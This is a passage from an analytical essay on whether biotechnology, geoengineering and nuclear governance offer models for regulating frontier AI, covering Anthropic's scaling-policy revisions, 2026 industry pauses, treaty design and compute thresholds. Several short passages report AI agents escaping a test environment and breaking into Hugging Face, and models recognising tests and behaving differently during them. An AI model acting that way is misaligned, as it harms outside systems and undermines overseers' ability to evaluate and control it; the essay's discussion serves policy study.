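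The difference in who checks is a choice, and it is more worrying. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its commitment to define the tests for each new level before building models of the level below. In May 2025 it narrowed the level 3 security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders, the same month it first applied that standard to a model. It said the main danger at that level came from large numbers of customers getting past the safeguards, not from the few employees with the skill to steal the weights. That may well be right, but a university that wanted to relax an NIH rule just before an experiment would have had to persuade someone else.

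### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to stop scaling up or delay release if it could build more capable models faster than it could put the matching safeguards in place. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* called this perhaps the policy's most notable feature, but the company replaced the promise in February 2026.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, its tests were too ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial had not settled the matter, and newer models were available by the time such studies ended. Second, the American government had turned away from safety rules and towards competitiveness. Third, some of the higher safeguards might be impossible for one company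 to achieve alone. The research organisation RAND had judged that protecting model weights against the most capable states was not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to some measures regardless of what its rivals do, and lists stronger ones that it recommends for the whole industry but will not adopt alone. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The policy still commits Anthropic to delay in some circumstances. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must wait until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors can make such an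 argument, it must match them. In the most likely situation, a close race with rivals whose precautions outsiders cannot see, Anthropic promises only to consider a pause seriously.

Checks on Anthropic have improved. The company must publish risk reports, and in some cases give independent reviewers an almost complete version and ask for public comments within 30 days. The reviewers must have no financial interest in the company. They must also be approved by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders who choose some of Anthropic's directors and can demand a review. The company also sets its own safety goals and publishes its progress towards them. For one goal, Anthropic itself compared its automated search for ways around its biological-weapons safeguards with the results of public contests, then declared the goal complete ahead of schedule in October 2026, according to its *Frontier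 Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026).

Critics took the revision as proof that such pledges are worthless. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and asked why any other company should now make them. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic replied in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post, that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if competitors made no similar commitments. His reading of the policy is fair, but he concedes the critics' main point, since a promise that lapses under intense competition gives little protection in the conditions people wanted it for.

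The policy did influence others. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, finds that such frameworks became a basis for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. As with Asilomar, private rules came first and public ones followed. However, the American laws mainly adopted the duty to write and publish a safety framework and left out the promise to stop.

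### The pauses of 2026

Companies began to pause a few months after Anthropic had explained why a company could not promise to do so alone. In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 18 August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. In September it suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models. According to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that the company had stopped a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security drive. OpenAI then delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done worse than its predecessor in safety tests.

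On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an open appeal, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He asked companies to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, democratic governments to work with industry on the pace of development, and the United States to seek coordination with China while keeping its chip export controls. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access unilaterally, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. On 29 September President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The Accord is soft law, and unlike the NIH, the White House attached no funding it could withhold.

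Anthropic's largest pause came on 30 November, eleven days after its shares began trading. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, the company postponed the start of its next model's main training from November to January and held back the general release of new advanced models. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the delay would last at least six weeks, and longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

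Competing firms do sometimes hold back. OpenAI's leaders said that the September pause did hurt the company's competitive position, as Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026) reports, and there is no obvious reason to doubt them. Investors may also mind such restraint less than people assume, since Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after its announcement. This is weak evidence, though, because unconfirmed rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption had circulated over the weekend and may have influenced some buyers.

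The pauses were also short and partial, and each company chose its own terms. On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra for professional use, less than two months after shelving the previous version. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) notes that neither company had announced a general halt, although employees of both had said that unreleased models were becoming harder to control. By contrast, the 1974 pause lasted about seven months and covered every laboratory doing the listed experiments. Those scientists published their work, so anyone who broke the pause would have had trouble benefiting from it without being discovered. An AI company can train a model and use it in-house without telling anyone.

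Anthropic's plan for recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI, gives a rough idea of how much restraint a company thinks it can manage alone. Amodei proposed that the law require developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own.

Leaders of both companies now say that voluntary action is not enough. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed on 22 November that developers agree on a common limit on capability until they can monitor their models better, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). A week later, Altman and Brockman argued that shared standards would keep cautious companies from falling behind, as Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei,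 2026) calls for legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and limit the speed of self-improvement.

Amodei still defends his "Race to the Top", in which a leading company adopts good practices and its rivals copy them to attract staff and customers. He tells recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular practice to mention it to the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become more interested in it. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi accepts that this happens but objects that Anthropic also pulls its rivals into a faster race towards superintelligence, and that even its best practices fall far short. Amodei concedes that leading the field speeds it up. Copying works for practices that are easy to adopt or attractive to recruits, but it is a poor way to spread long delays, because a rival gains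 by not copying them.

Rival developers could not set a common ceiling of Pachocki's kind by private agreement. Ball warns that companies risk breaking antitrust law even by sharing safety information directly, and an agreement not to build better products looks much more like a cartel. He would instead have private certifiers set standards, with the government authorising and overseeing them. A developer that chose to join and met a certifier's standard would be protected from lawsuits over harm that its customers cause by misusing its models.

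That protection would serve the same purpose as the NIH's grants, because companies would want it and the government could take it away. It is a cleverer incentive than anything in the Accord, but it has a serious drawback, since the threat of being sued also gives companies a reason to be careful. Competing certifiers would also be tempted to win clients with easy standards, though Ball includes safeguards against this. And the scheme would offer nothing to a developer that worked in secret and sold nothing, since it would have no customers whose misuse could get it sued.

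## The case against using either field as a model

Critics of using biotechnology and geoengineering law as models for AI make three claims that people often conflate. Some say the rules achieved too little to be worth copying. Some say nuclear energy is a better precedent. Others say AI differs so much from every older technology that any comparison will mislead. Each claim needs its own answer, and the last two conflict, since a nuclear model also relies on a comparison with an older technology.

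### Did the older rules fail?

*Technology and International Institutions*, by Florian Rabitz (2023), a political scientist at Kaunas University of Technology, compares international rules for biotechnology, climate engineering, and mining in areas beyond any country's jurisdiction. Rabitz measures the rules by their scope and depth. Scope is how much of the problem they cover. Depth combines their legal standing, from binding treaty to technical guidance, with their precision and the means of securing compliance, which include monitoring, penalties, money, and technical help. He also studies cases where states had reason to act but adopted nothing. The members of the UN climate convention, for example, have no rules on solar geoengineering. Leaving out such cases would make international institutions look more responsive than they are.

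Rough ratings on this yardstick, which are not Rabitz's own, largely bear the critics out.

| Instrument | Legal standing | Precision | Means of securing compliance | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartagena Protocol | Binding | High for first shipments | Reports, a compliance committee, an online database | Narrow: mainly seed and other organisms for release |
| CBD decision X/33 | Not binding | Low | Requests for reports | Broad: most climate-related geoengineering |
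| London Protocol amendment | Binding once in force | High | National permits | Narrow: only ocean fertilisation so far |
| CBD decision 14/19 | Not binding | Low | None | Narrow: gene drive releases |
| Council of Europe AI convention | Binding once in force | Low | Reports to the other parties | Broad, but without defence and with much discretion over companies |

None of these imposes precise, binding duties across a wide range of activities. States accepted precise duties for a small class of shipments, and they addressed geoengineering as a whole only in a non-binding decision.

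Rabitz gives three explanations for weak rules. The first is conflicting interests. If every state stands to gain from an agreement, they argue mainly over who gains most. If some stand to lose, negotiators settle for what the most reluctant will accept, unless they can offer the losers concessions on another issue. The second is poor fit with existing law. Governments could extend nuclear safety agreements to a new type of small reactor without much argument, but where older rules give little guidance, each government favours the interpretation that suits it. The third is that officials may not clearly understand what they are regulating, and they hesitate to make precise promises about something whose boundaries and effects they cannot describe.

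In that chapter Rabitz mentions AI only as another example of a transformative technology, alongside hydrogen and cold fusion, but his explanations apply to it fairly readily. The United States and China each want to lead in AI, and both would suffer if one mistook a stray AI agent for an attack, so his theory predicts that they would agree on how to handle incidents and on little else. They reached roughly that kind of narrow agreement in September 2026.

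Rabitz presents his explanations as tendencies rather than testable hypotheses, and because they interact, it is hard to tell how much each contributed. He also assumes that deeper and broader rules are usually better, because he considers too little regulation a more serious problem than too much. By that standard, the refusal of a gene drive moratorium was a weak result, but many African governments thought it was the right one. Rabitz has also made his sympathies on geoengineering public. He contributed to a blog post by Bruggink, Low and colleagues, *Solar geoengineering for profit*, which grew out of discussions within the Non-Use Agreement campaign.

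The world "isn't doing terribly well in averting global ecological collapse", Rabitz said in KTU's *The governance gap* (2023), an article from his university's news service. But he blames the problems themselves more than the institutions. In his view, treaties on these subjects disappoint because states have incompatible interests and the science is uncertain, and voluntary schemes would face the same obstacles. The Kyoto Protocol did not cut emissions enough, but he sees no reason to think that companies' voluntary pledges would have done better.

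This is a good answer to anyone who would replace treaties with corporate promises. It also weakens the case for copying the treaties, because if the problem matters more than the form of the rules, a well-drafted text will achieve little where interests clash. But Rabitz may underrate the form of the rules. The Financial Action Task Force changed money-laundering laws in many countries without a treaty, largely because countries that ignored it risked losing access to markets. Parts of a disappointing regime can still be useful, too. Mexico cited the non-binding decision X/33 when it moved against Make Sunsets.

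*A theory of international technology regulation* (2025) makes a more pessimistic argument, that states struggle to regulate a new technology early because they do not know what it will do and because the ability to develop it is unevenly spread. Agreement becomes easier in principle as uncertainty falls, but by then industries, infrastructure and official habits have grown up around the technology and its first rules, and states find it hard to change course. The rules become firmer without changing much in substance. The argument develops a dilemma that the British scholar David Collingridge described in 1980, in which a technology is easiest to control early on, when people do not yet know whether it needs controlling.

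AI may face both difficulties at once, because experts still disagree about what frontier models will be able to do in a few years, and companies, investors and armed forces have already committed themselves to the technology. If so, waiting for more certainty would do more harm than it did with LMOs. The theory also weakens the case for replacing biotechnology law with nuclear law as a model, since its two examples of the same pattern are nuclear power and synthetic biology.

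Nuclear safety does seem to fit. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, states negotiated the binding Convention on Nuclear Safety, but it relies on countries reviewing one another's reports and has no penalties. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Switzerland proposed an amendment that would have pressed operators to bring old reactors closer to the safety standards for new ones. In 2015 the parties adopted a non-binding declaration instead.

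### The nuclear alternative

In 2023 the UN Secretary-General, the Pope and several company leaders called for an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), mostly without describing how it would work. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposed a design in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). It starts with national governments, which would require developers to notify them of training runs above a compute threshold, initially about 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Governments might later require approval before a run began and again before release.

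An International AI Agency would agree on common safeguards and check that states and companies kept to them. At first it would compare published documents with what companies had promised. Later it might monitor chips remotely, without revealing what they compute, and perhaps inspect the largest data centres. Like the IAEA, it would both help countries benefit from the technology and guard against misuse.

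The penalty would come from a separate Secure Chips Agreement, based on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Article III of the NPT forbids parties to export nuclear material and certain equipment to non-nuclear-weapon states unless IAEA safeguards apply. Under Belfield's agreement, the countries that make the most advanced AI chips would withhold large quantities of them from any state the agency had not found compliant. He expects the threat to last because stockpiled chips soon become outdated. Withholding chips would also be easier than applying the trade ban that Trager and colleagues proposed, since customs officers can recognise a shipment of chips.

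The design depends on several features of nuclear technology, and AI shares only some of them.

| Feature of nuclear technology | Frontier AI |
|---|---|
| It needs a scarce physical input | Shared for training: large numbers of specialised chips |
| Few suppliers make the key equipment | Shared, and more strongly: 1–3 companies at many steps, against 6–59 makers of each controlled nuclear item |
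| Facilities are large and hard to hide | Shared for the largest training runs |
| The dangerous product is itself scarce | Not shared: anyone who has the weights can copy them |
| Physics sets a fairly stable danger level | Not shared: better methods achieve the same ability with less compute |
| Civilian and weapons material differ measurably | Not shared: the same weights can serve both purposes |
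| The rival superpowers wanted to stop the spread | Doubtful |

Belfield makes a good case on hardware. He suggests that if the previous decade's growth continues, a training run in 2030 could use 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP, ten thousand times as much as GPT-4. That would take tens of millions of chips and about 5 gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people uses. Few organisations could afford such a run, and it would be hard to hide. The agreement would not affect most computing, because fewer than one in 400,000 chips is an advanced AI chip.

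The nuclear comparison is weaker once training ends. A reactor usually needs uranium containing 3–5% U-235, and a bomb needs about 90%, so inspectors can measure how far a country has moved towards a weapon. A bomb-maker must also obtain new material for every bomb, whereas a thief can copy a model's weights at almost no cost. Controls on chips would still limit how many copies the thief could run, but they would not recover the stolen model, so the nuclear design shares a weakness with the Cartagena procedure. Unlike that procedure, the nuclear design covers a developer's in-house work.

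Belfield answers three common criticisms. The first is that governments do not agree about the danger. He replies that the leading ones already treat frontier AI as a possible security threat, and that independent tests will supply more evidence. The second is that software is intangible, and he replies that training it is not. The third is that the IAEA has failed, and he points to its 178 member states and its success in building agreement on safeguards. His second reply is sound as far as training goes. His third needs qualifying, because the agency can report a problem but relies on other governments to act on it. Its inspectors found discrepancies in North Korea's declarations in 1992, but the agency could not stop the country from leaving the NPT in 2003 and testing a bomb three years later.

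China is the larger problem. In August 1967, at the height of the Vietnam War, the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the NPT because neither wanted more countries to have the bomb. Belfield thinks his agency would more likely begin with American allies and without China, because of US-Chinese rivalry, American fears of espionage and Chinese anger at the export controls on which his plan builds. He notes that the Secure Chips Agreement would at least give China a way to regain access. But an agreement without China would resemble a suppliers' club more than the NPT, and it would not bind one of the two countries that lead the field.

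Belfield also says that his whole plan assumes progress will keep depending on ever larger amounts of compute. If developers found much more efficient methods, or learned to train a model across many scattered sites, his proposals would be "much less motivating". Even on favourable assumptions, the institutions would take years or decades to build. The IAEA opened in 1957 with safeguards for research reactors and small power reactors, and did not have a model agreement for wider inspections until the early 1970s.

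### One central body or several

People who want a treaty, whether on a nuclear or an environmental model, often want a single organisation to run it. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) find that centralisation has a mixed record in the history of other fields.

A central body has more power than several separate ones. Negotiators of environmental treaties, for example, have avoided trade measures for fear of conflict with the rules of the WTO, which is a central body for trade. Environmental law has no central authority, and its treaties have sometimes worked against each other. The Montreal Protocol encouraged industry to replace chemicals that damage the ozone layer with hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases, and its parties agreed to phase these down only in 2016. Taking part in one central body also costs less. Small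 countries and charities cannot send delegates to dozens of separate meetings, and every organisation that works on AI has to hire from the same small pool of experts.

Central bodies are slow to create. Negotiators took about three years to write the Kyoto Protocol, and it took another eight to enter into force. Large memberships slow agreement further. In 1947, 19 countries needed eight months to agree on tariff cuts of 26%, while in the round that began in 1986, 125 countries needed 91 months to agree on cuts of 38%. Lobbyists may also find it easier to capture one institution than many. If a central institution fails, much of the governance system fails with it, and if it survives without achieving anything, it can block a better arrangement.

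Cihon and colleagues consider the trade-off between membership and ambition especially hard to avoid. The Paris Agreement contains few binding duties partly because its negotiators wanted the American president to be able to join without Senate approval, and the United States left anyway. A central AI body might likewise have to choose between strict rules and having the leading powers as members.

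Some effects of dividing a subject among several institutions could be good or bad. States can move a dispute to whichever institution suits them. Rich countries did this with intellectual property, which they moved away from the UN's trade and development body and eventually into the WTO. But campaigners against landmines also left a deadlocked forum, and they got their treaty. Separate agreements can also merge over time, as the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade and various regional and sectoral agreements did in the WTO, although that took decades.

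Cihon and colleagues conclude that a well-designed body with a manageable set of related tasks could help, but that locking in a bad design might be "a fate worse than fragmentation". Until the choice is clearer, they would monitor whether the existing bodies contradict one another, cooperate, and fill gaps without direction from above. This is sensible, if cautious, and later events at the WTO, their main example, support the caution. The WTO's Appellate Body had been a powerful central court for twenty years, but it lost the ability to hear new appeals in December 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of new members.

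They also warn that centralisation may solve the wrong problem if the real obstacle is great-power rivalry. This warning fits Rabitz's view that the problem matters more than the institution, and applies as much to an IAEA for AI as to a new version of the CBD.

### Does any comparison help?

The most sweeping critics would reject all these proposals because AI differs too much from both fields. AI is general-purpose, so the same model can draft a letter or look for a flaw in a bank's software. Assessors can ask what a modified maize plant will do in a particular environment, but nobody can list everything that people will do with a general-purpose model. AI is also central to the economy, whereas solar geoengineering has almost no customers. Governments that easily discouraged geoengineering may therefore refuse to slow AI.

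AI systems can also act to evade controls. Engineers design a sealed laboratory on the assumption that the organism inside is not trying to escape. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had first escaped a test environment, and developers have reported that some models can recognise a test and behave differently during it. A good test result is therefore weaker evidence of safety for an AI model than for a genetically modified seed.

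A comparison can also prejudge how a technology should be governed. Rabitz observes that people in many countries regard crops with transferred genes as unnatural and dangerous but accept crops that breeders mutated with radioactive cobalt. People regulate a technology according to what they think it is, so someone who thinks of AI as a kind of bomb will want different rules from someone who thinks of it as a kind of electricity.

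These differences are real, but the critics conclude too much from them. Cihon and colleagues call the claim that AI is too varied for coherent regulation important but not entirely convincing. Energy and the environment also have unclear boundaries, yet most governments have ministries for them. An international body could govern a group of related problems, such as military uses, or an input such as computing power, without governing everything called AI. Even a lawyer who rejected every comparison would still need licences, inspections or duties to give notice, all of which other fields developed first.

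Analysts of solar geoengineering have begun to study AI, chiefly as a warning. The Alliance for Just Deliberation on Solar Geoengineering (DSG), the non-profit that Shuchi Talati founded, has announced a series of essays on other technologies. In *When Governance Lags*, Peterson and Nicholson (2026) introduce the series with three examples. They use gene editing to show technical ability moving faster than institutions, carbon dioxide removal to show how a new response to climate change can outgrow its rules, and AI to show how difficult restraint is when states are seeking security. They want the examples to provide "orientation rather than prediction". The essay is a commentary that presents no new evidence about AI, and they call it partial and tentative.

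*From moratorium to mandate*, a commentary from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), argues more bluntly that Europe learned "the hard way" from AI what happens when rules lag behind private investment. It was published after EU foreign ministers issued a statement on solar geoengineering in April 2026. The company Stardust Solutions had raised $60 million, while the EU had spent less than €7 million on stratospheric aerosol research in over a decade. CFG wants a moratorium on deployment, but also public research, so that governments need not rely on a company's account of its own product. The commentary does not explain what went wrong with AI, and Europe is an odd example, since the EU adopted binding rules for AI developers in 2024 and has none for aerosol injection. The case for independent public research is persuasive without the comparison to AI.

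Geoengineering analysts also look to the nuclear field. CFG's *Introducing SAFEGEOGOV*, which describes a research project on future scenarios, lists nuclear non-proliferation among its team's specialities. DSG's *Governance Analogies from High-Risk Technologies* compares legal forms across several fields and favours a mix of international agreements, transparency and liability rules. It warns that no analogy is perfect and that some fields mainly show what to avoid. Using a comparison as a warning is reasonable, because a warning only has to identify a possible mistake, while a borrowed legal rule has to work in its new setting.

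### Testing a borrowed device

A rule that works in one field may not work in another that lacks the conditions for its success, as environmental law has already shown. Cihon and colleagues trace the method of setting each country a target and a date from European agreements on air pollution to the Montreal Protocol, and then to the Kyoto Protocol. The method worked very well for the ozone layer, where a small number of chemical companies made the harmful substances, substitutes were on the way, and parties restricted trade with countries that stayed out. The Kyoto Protocol also dealt with the atmosphere, but carbon dioxide comes from almost every part of an economy, and the treaty had no comparable trade restrictions. The United States never ratified it, and Canada withdrew.

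So the useful question is whether a particular device would have what it needs in order to work, however much or little AI resembles the field it comes from. Six conditions matter most:

- **An observable trigger.** Officials must be able to tell, before the harm, whether the rule applies. Computation passes this test better than "superintelligence" does.
- **Somebody in control.** When the rule applies, an identifiable person or company must still be able to stop or limit the activity. The developer of a hosted model can, but not one that has published the weights.
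- **A reason to comply.** Obedience must cost less than evasion, or other people must be able to make it so, as the NIH did with its grants.
- **A legal footing.** The rule must bind the people it restrains, or build on a duty they already have, and it must survive a challenge under other law, such as trade law.
- **A workable speed.** Governments must be able to bring the rule into force and revise it before it becomes obsolete.
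- **The necessary members.** The rule must cover everyone who could defeat its purpose. How many that is depends on how much harm a single outsider could do.

The same questions apply to devices from nuclear law. Belfield's chip rule has an observable trigger, identifiable companies control the chip supply, and the rule gives importing states a strong reason to comply. It does badly on membership, and its speed depends on how quickly governments can adjust the threshold as training methods improve.

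The conditions should not be used as a checklist that gives a device a final pass or fail, because a weakness in one place can sometimes be offset elsewhere. For example, a licence requirement for training can make up for the lack of control after a model is published. Devices also depend on one another. The NPT's export rule would achieve little without IAEA inspectors, and countries using the Cartagena consent procedure would be guessing without a risk assessment. The test should also account for AI's ability to act. A rule that relies on a model's behaviour under examination has an observable trigger only if examiners can tell when the model is behaving differently because it is being examined.

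## Can the regulated activity be defined and detected?

Officials can apply a rule only if they know which activities it covers and can detect them. The Cartagena Protocol carefully defined living modified organisms in 2000, but within about fifteen years laboratories were making plants that may or may not fit the definition. The definition in the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has aged much better, but no inspectors check whether members comply with the convention. Rules for frontier AI could face either problem.

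### Genome editing and the LMO definition

The protocol's two conditions for an LMO are a novel combination of genetic material and the use of modern biotechnology. In 2000 they nearly always occurred together, because engineers mostly inserted genes from other species, such as a bacterial gene that lets maize kill insects. Genome editing made it possible to use modern biotechnology without necessarily creating a novel combination. In the simplest case, a laboratory uses CRISPR to cut a chosen gene in a plant, and the cell repairs the break. The repair often adds or drops a few letters of DNA, which switches the gene off. Breeders then select offspring that no longer carry the CRISPR genes. The finished plant contains no DNA from another species, and the same small change could have arisen by chance in a field.

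The laboratory clearly used modern biotechnology, but governments disagree about whether the result is a novel combination. Japan, a party to the protocol, decided in 2019 that an edited organism is not one if no inserted DNA remains, and Japanese consumers have been able to buy an edited tomato since 2021. In the EU, also a party, the Court of Justice ruled in 2018 that edited organisms fall under European law on genetically modified organisms, which has its own definition of such organisms. In December 2025, EU negotiators provisionally agreed to exempt many edited plants from most of that law.

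The dispute also affects enforcement. Laboratories can find older modified crops by searching for a few inserted sequences that many of them share. In 2019 the EU's network of testing laboratories reported that it might detect a small edit if it knew where to look, but could not prove that editing rather than natural mutation had produced it. Whether a plant is an LMO depends on how it was made, and the plant may hold no evidence of that. Similarly, an inspector who finds a file of AI model weights can count the parameters but cannot reliably tell from them how much computation went into training.

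Negotiators have also failed to agree on a definition of synthetic biology, roughly the design and construction of new genetic sequences and organisms. Rabitz, Reynolds and Tsioumani note in *Emerging Technologies in Biodiversity Governance* that the CBD has worked with a 2016 definition that its conference of the parties never endorsed. They find it unclear how synthetic biology under this definition differs from ordinary biotechnology. A gene drive may fall outside the definition, although CBD meetings discuss gene drives as part of synthetic biology. In 2016 the parties acknowledged that the Cartagena Protocol might not cover some products of synthetic biology.

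According to Rabitz and colleagues, part of the dispute is about whether to regulate a technology as risky in itself or to assess each product. Canada assesses crops by product, so a plant with a novel trait needs a safety assessment however the breeder produced it. AI regulators face the same choice between compute thresholds, which depend on how a developer made a model, and capability tests, which measure what the model can do.

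### Genetic data and the Cali Fund

The CBD gives countries a claim to share in the profits that others make from their genetic resources. It defines genetic resources as "genetic material" containing "functional units of heredity". When negotiators wrote those words, a drug company that wanted a gene from a Peruvian plant needed a piece of the plant, so Peru could insist on an agreement before anyone collected it. Now the company can often download the gene's sequence from a public database. The CBD calls such data digital sequence information (DSI). Most developed countries argued that data is not material, so the rules did not apply. Developing countries replied that this interpretation would make the Nagoya Protocol, the 2010 treaty on benefit-sharing, obsolete.

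The parties took until 2022 to agree that users of DSI should share the benefits, and until 2024 to agree on the Cali Fund, which collects the money. They gave up on tracing each sequence to each user. Only 16% of the sequences in the three main public databases list a country of origin, according to Asianet Newsable's *Global Biodiversity Fund Still Awaits Corporate Payments* (2026), and people download data from these databases 34 million times a year, often anonymously.

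Under the Cali Fund, a business that benefits from digital sequence information (DSI) should pay 1% of its profits or 0.1% of its revenue if it exceeds two of three limits: $20 million in assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit. Mondaq's *The Cali Fund And DSI* reports that governments had still not agreed on a definition of DSI after creating the fund. DNA and RNA sequences count, but data on proteins and on the chemicals that cells produce may or may not. The definition matters less under a company-wide formula, because a large drug company owes the same amount however many sequences it uses.

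Almost no companies have paid into the UN biodiversity fund. In October 2026, The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* reported that it had received $7,085 from three companies. Asianet Newsable reports that the total had reached $10,588 from five companies by 10 November, against an expected $1 billion a year. At their October conference, the parties postponed decisions on the fund's rules until 2028.

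The definition is only partly to blame. Payment is voluntary, and a company may see little reason to pay if its competitors do not. A Greenpeace expert quoted in Common Dreams' *Global Summit Ends Without Securing Finance Commitments Needed to Protect Biodiversity* (2026) accuses large corporations of fighting to keep it voluntary. But a voluntary fund was also the most the parties could agree on after years of arguing about whether their treaty covered data at all.

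Model weights are data too. The United States came closest to treating them as ordinary exports in January 2025, when the Commerce Department put export controls on the weights of closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The rule exempted published weights, and in May, just before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would withdraw the rule. A model's abilities can also spread without its weights through distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on a stronger model's answers, much as a laboratory can use a plant's genetic sequence without having the plant.

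Lawmakers could follow the Cali Fund and regulate the company. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), by Dean Ball and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan, proposes applying frontier rules to developers that spend more than a set amount on AI research. Accounts are easier to audit than training methods. But a spending threshold would not cover a small firm that distils a large model, or a thief who steals one. Leaving out small firms matters little for the Cali Fund because they would have paid little anyway, but a small firm with a dangerous AI model could do as much damage as a large one.

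### The EU's compute threshold

Most AI laws that single out frontier models use a numerical threshold. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its developer used a total of more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train it. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will, so officials can hear of a large model before training ends. The developer can argue that its model should not be classified this way, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold, for example after an alert from its scientific panel. The legal definition is based on whether a model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and training compute is a convenient proxy.

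The standard way to estimate compute in advance is to multiply six by the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a word or piece of a word) and by the number of tokens in the training data. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold and about a sixth of the estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 21 months earlier. DeepSeek-V3 nevertheless scored higher than GPT-4 on most published tests.

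Better training methods therefore erode a fixed threshold. If a given capability takes *C* FLOP today and the requirement falls by a factor of *r* each year, the same capability takes *C*/*r*<sup>*t*</sup> after *t* years. For a capability that takes 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP at the start:

| Years later | Compute needed if it falls 3-fold a year | Compute needed if it falls 6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
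| 1 | 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 1.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 2.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 4.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 7.7 × 10<sup>21</sup> |

After two years, a developer could match the original model with between 3% and 11% of the compute and have no duty to notify anyone. The Commission's guidelines treat 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose at all. Within three years, at the faster rate, a developer could match the original model with less compute than that.

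The true rate is uncertain. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, or fallen nearly threefold a year. The range was five to fourteen months, or 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), by Ho and colleagues, put many models and tests on a single scale and found faster progress, nearer sixfold a year, but with enough uncertainty that threefold remains plausible. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, argues that much of the measured gain appears only in large training runs. If so, small developers are catching up more slowly than the table implies. These estimates are also averages over many tests, and the compute needed for a specific dangerous skill could fall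 at quite a different rate.

The Commission can change the figure without new legislation, but whether it should raise or lower it depends on the threshold's purpose. If the aim is to watch the newest models because nobody knows what they can do, the threshold should rise as training runs grow. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP by June 2025, and regulators cannot study all of them closely. If the aim is to control a known ability, such as giving useful help to someone building a biological weapon, the threshold should fall each year as models need less training compute to reach that ability. A single threshold cannot serve both aims, and the Act does not make clear which one it is meant to serve.

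Countries negotiating a treaty would also bargain over the compute threshold. CEPA's *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* reports that in conventional arms talks China took care to propose thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own. A country whose developers do more with fewer chips would similarly gain from a high threshold.

### Testing what a model can do

A rule could instead apply to any model that tests show to have dangerous abilities, as Anthropic's safety levels do. This would cover small, efficient models that a compute threshold misses, and it would not need annual adjustment. But the test results come only after some training, and by then the model may already be worth stealing.

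A test's result also depends on how hard the testers try to draw out the model's abilities. *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (2023), by Tom Davidson and colleagues, reviewed cheap improvements such as giving a model tools or better prompts. Most raised test scores as much as training with five times the compute would have, and some as much as training with twenty times the compute. A model that fails a test may therefore pass it a few months later with the same weights and better tools. This makes a failure weaker evidence than a pass, which is good evidence that the model has the ability.

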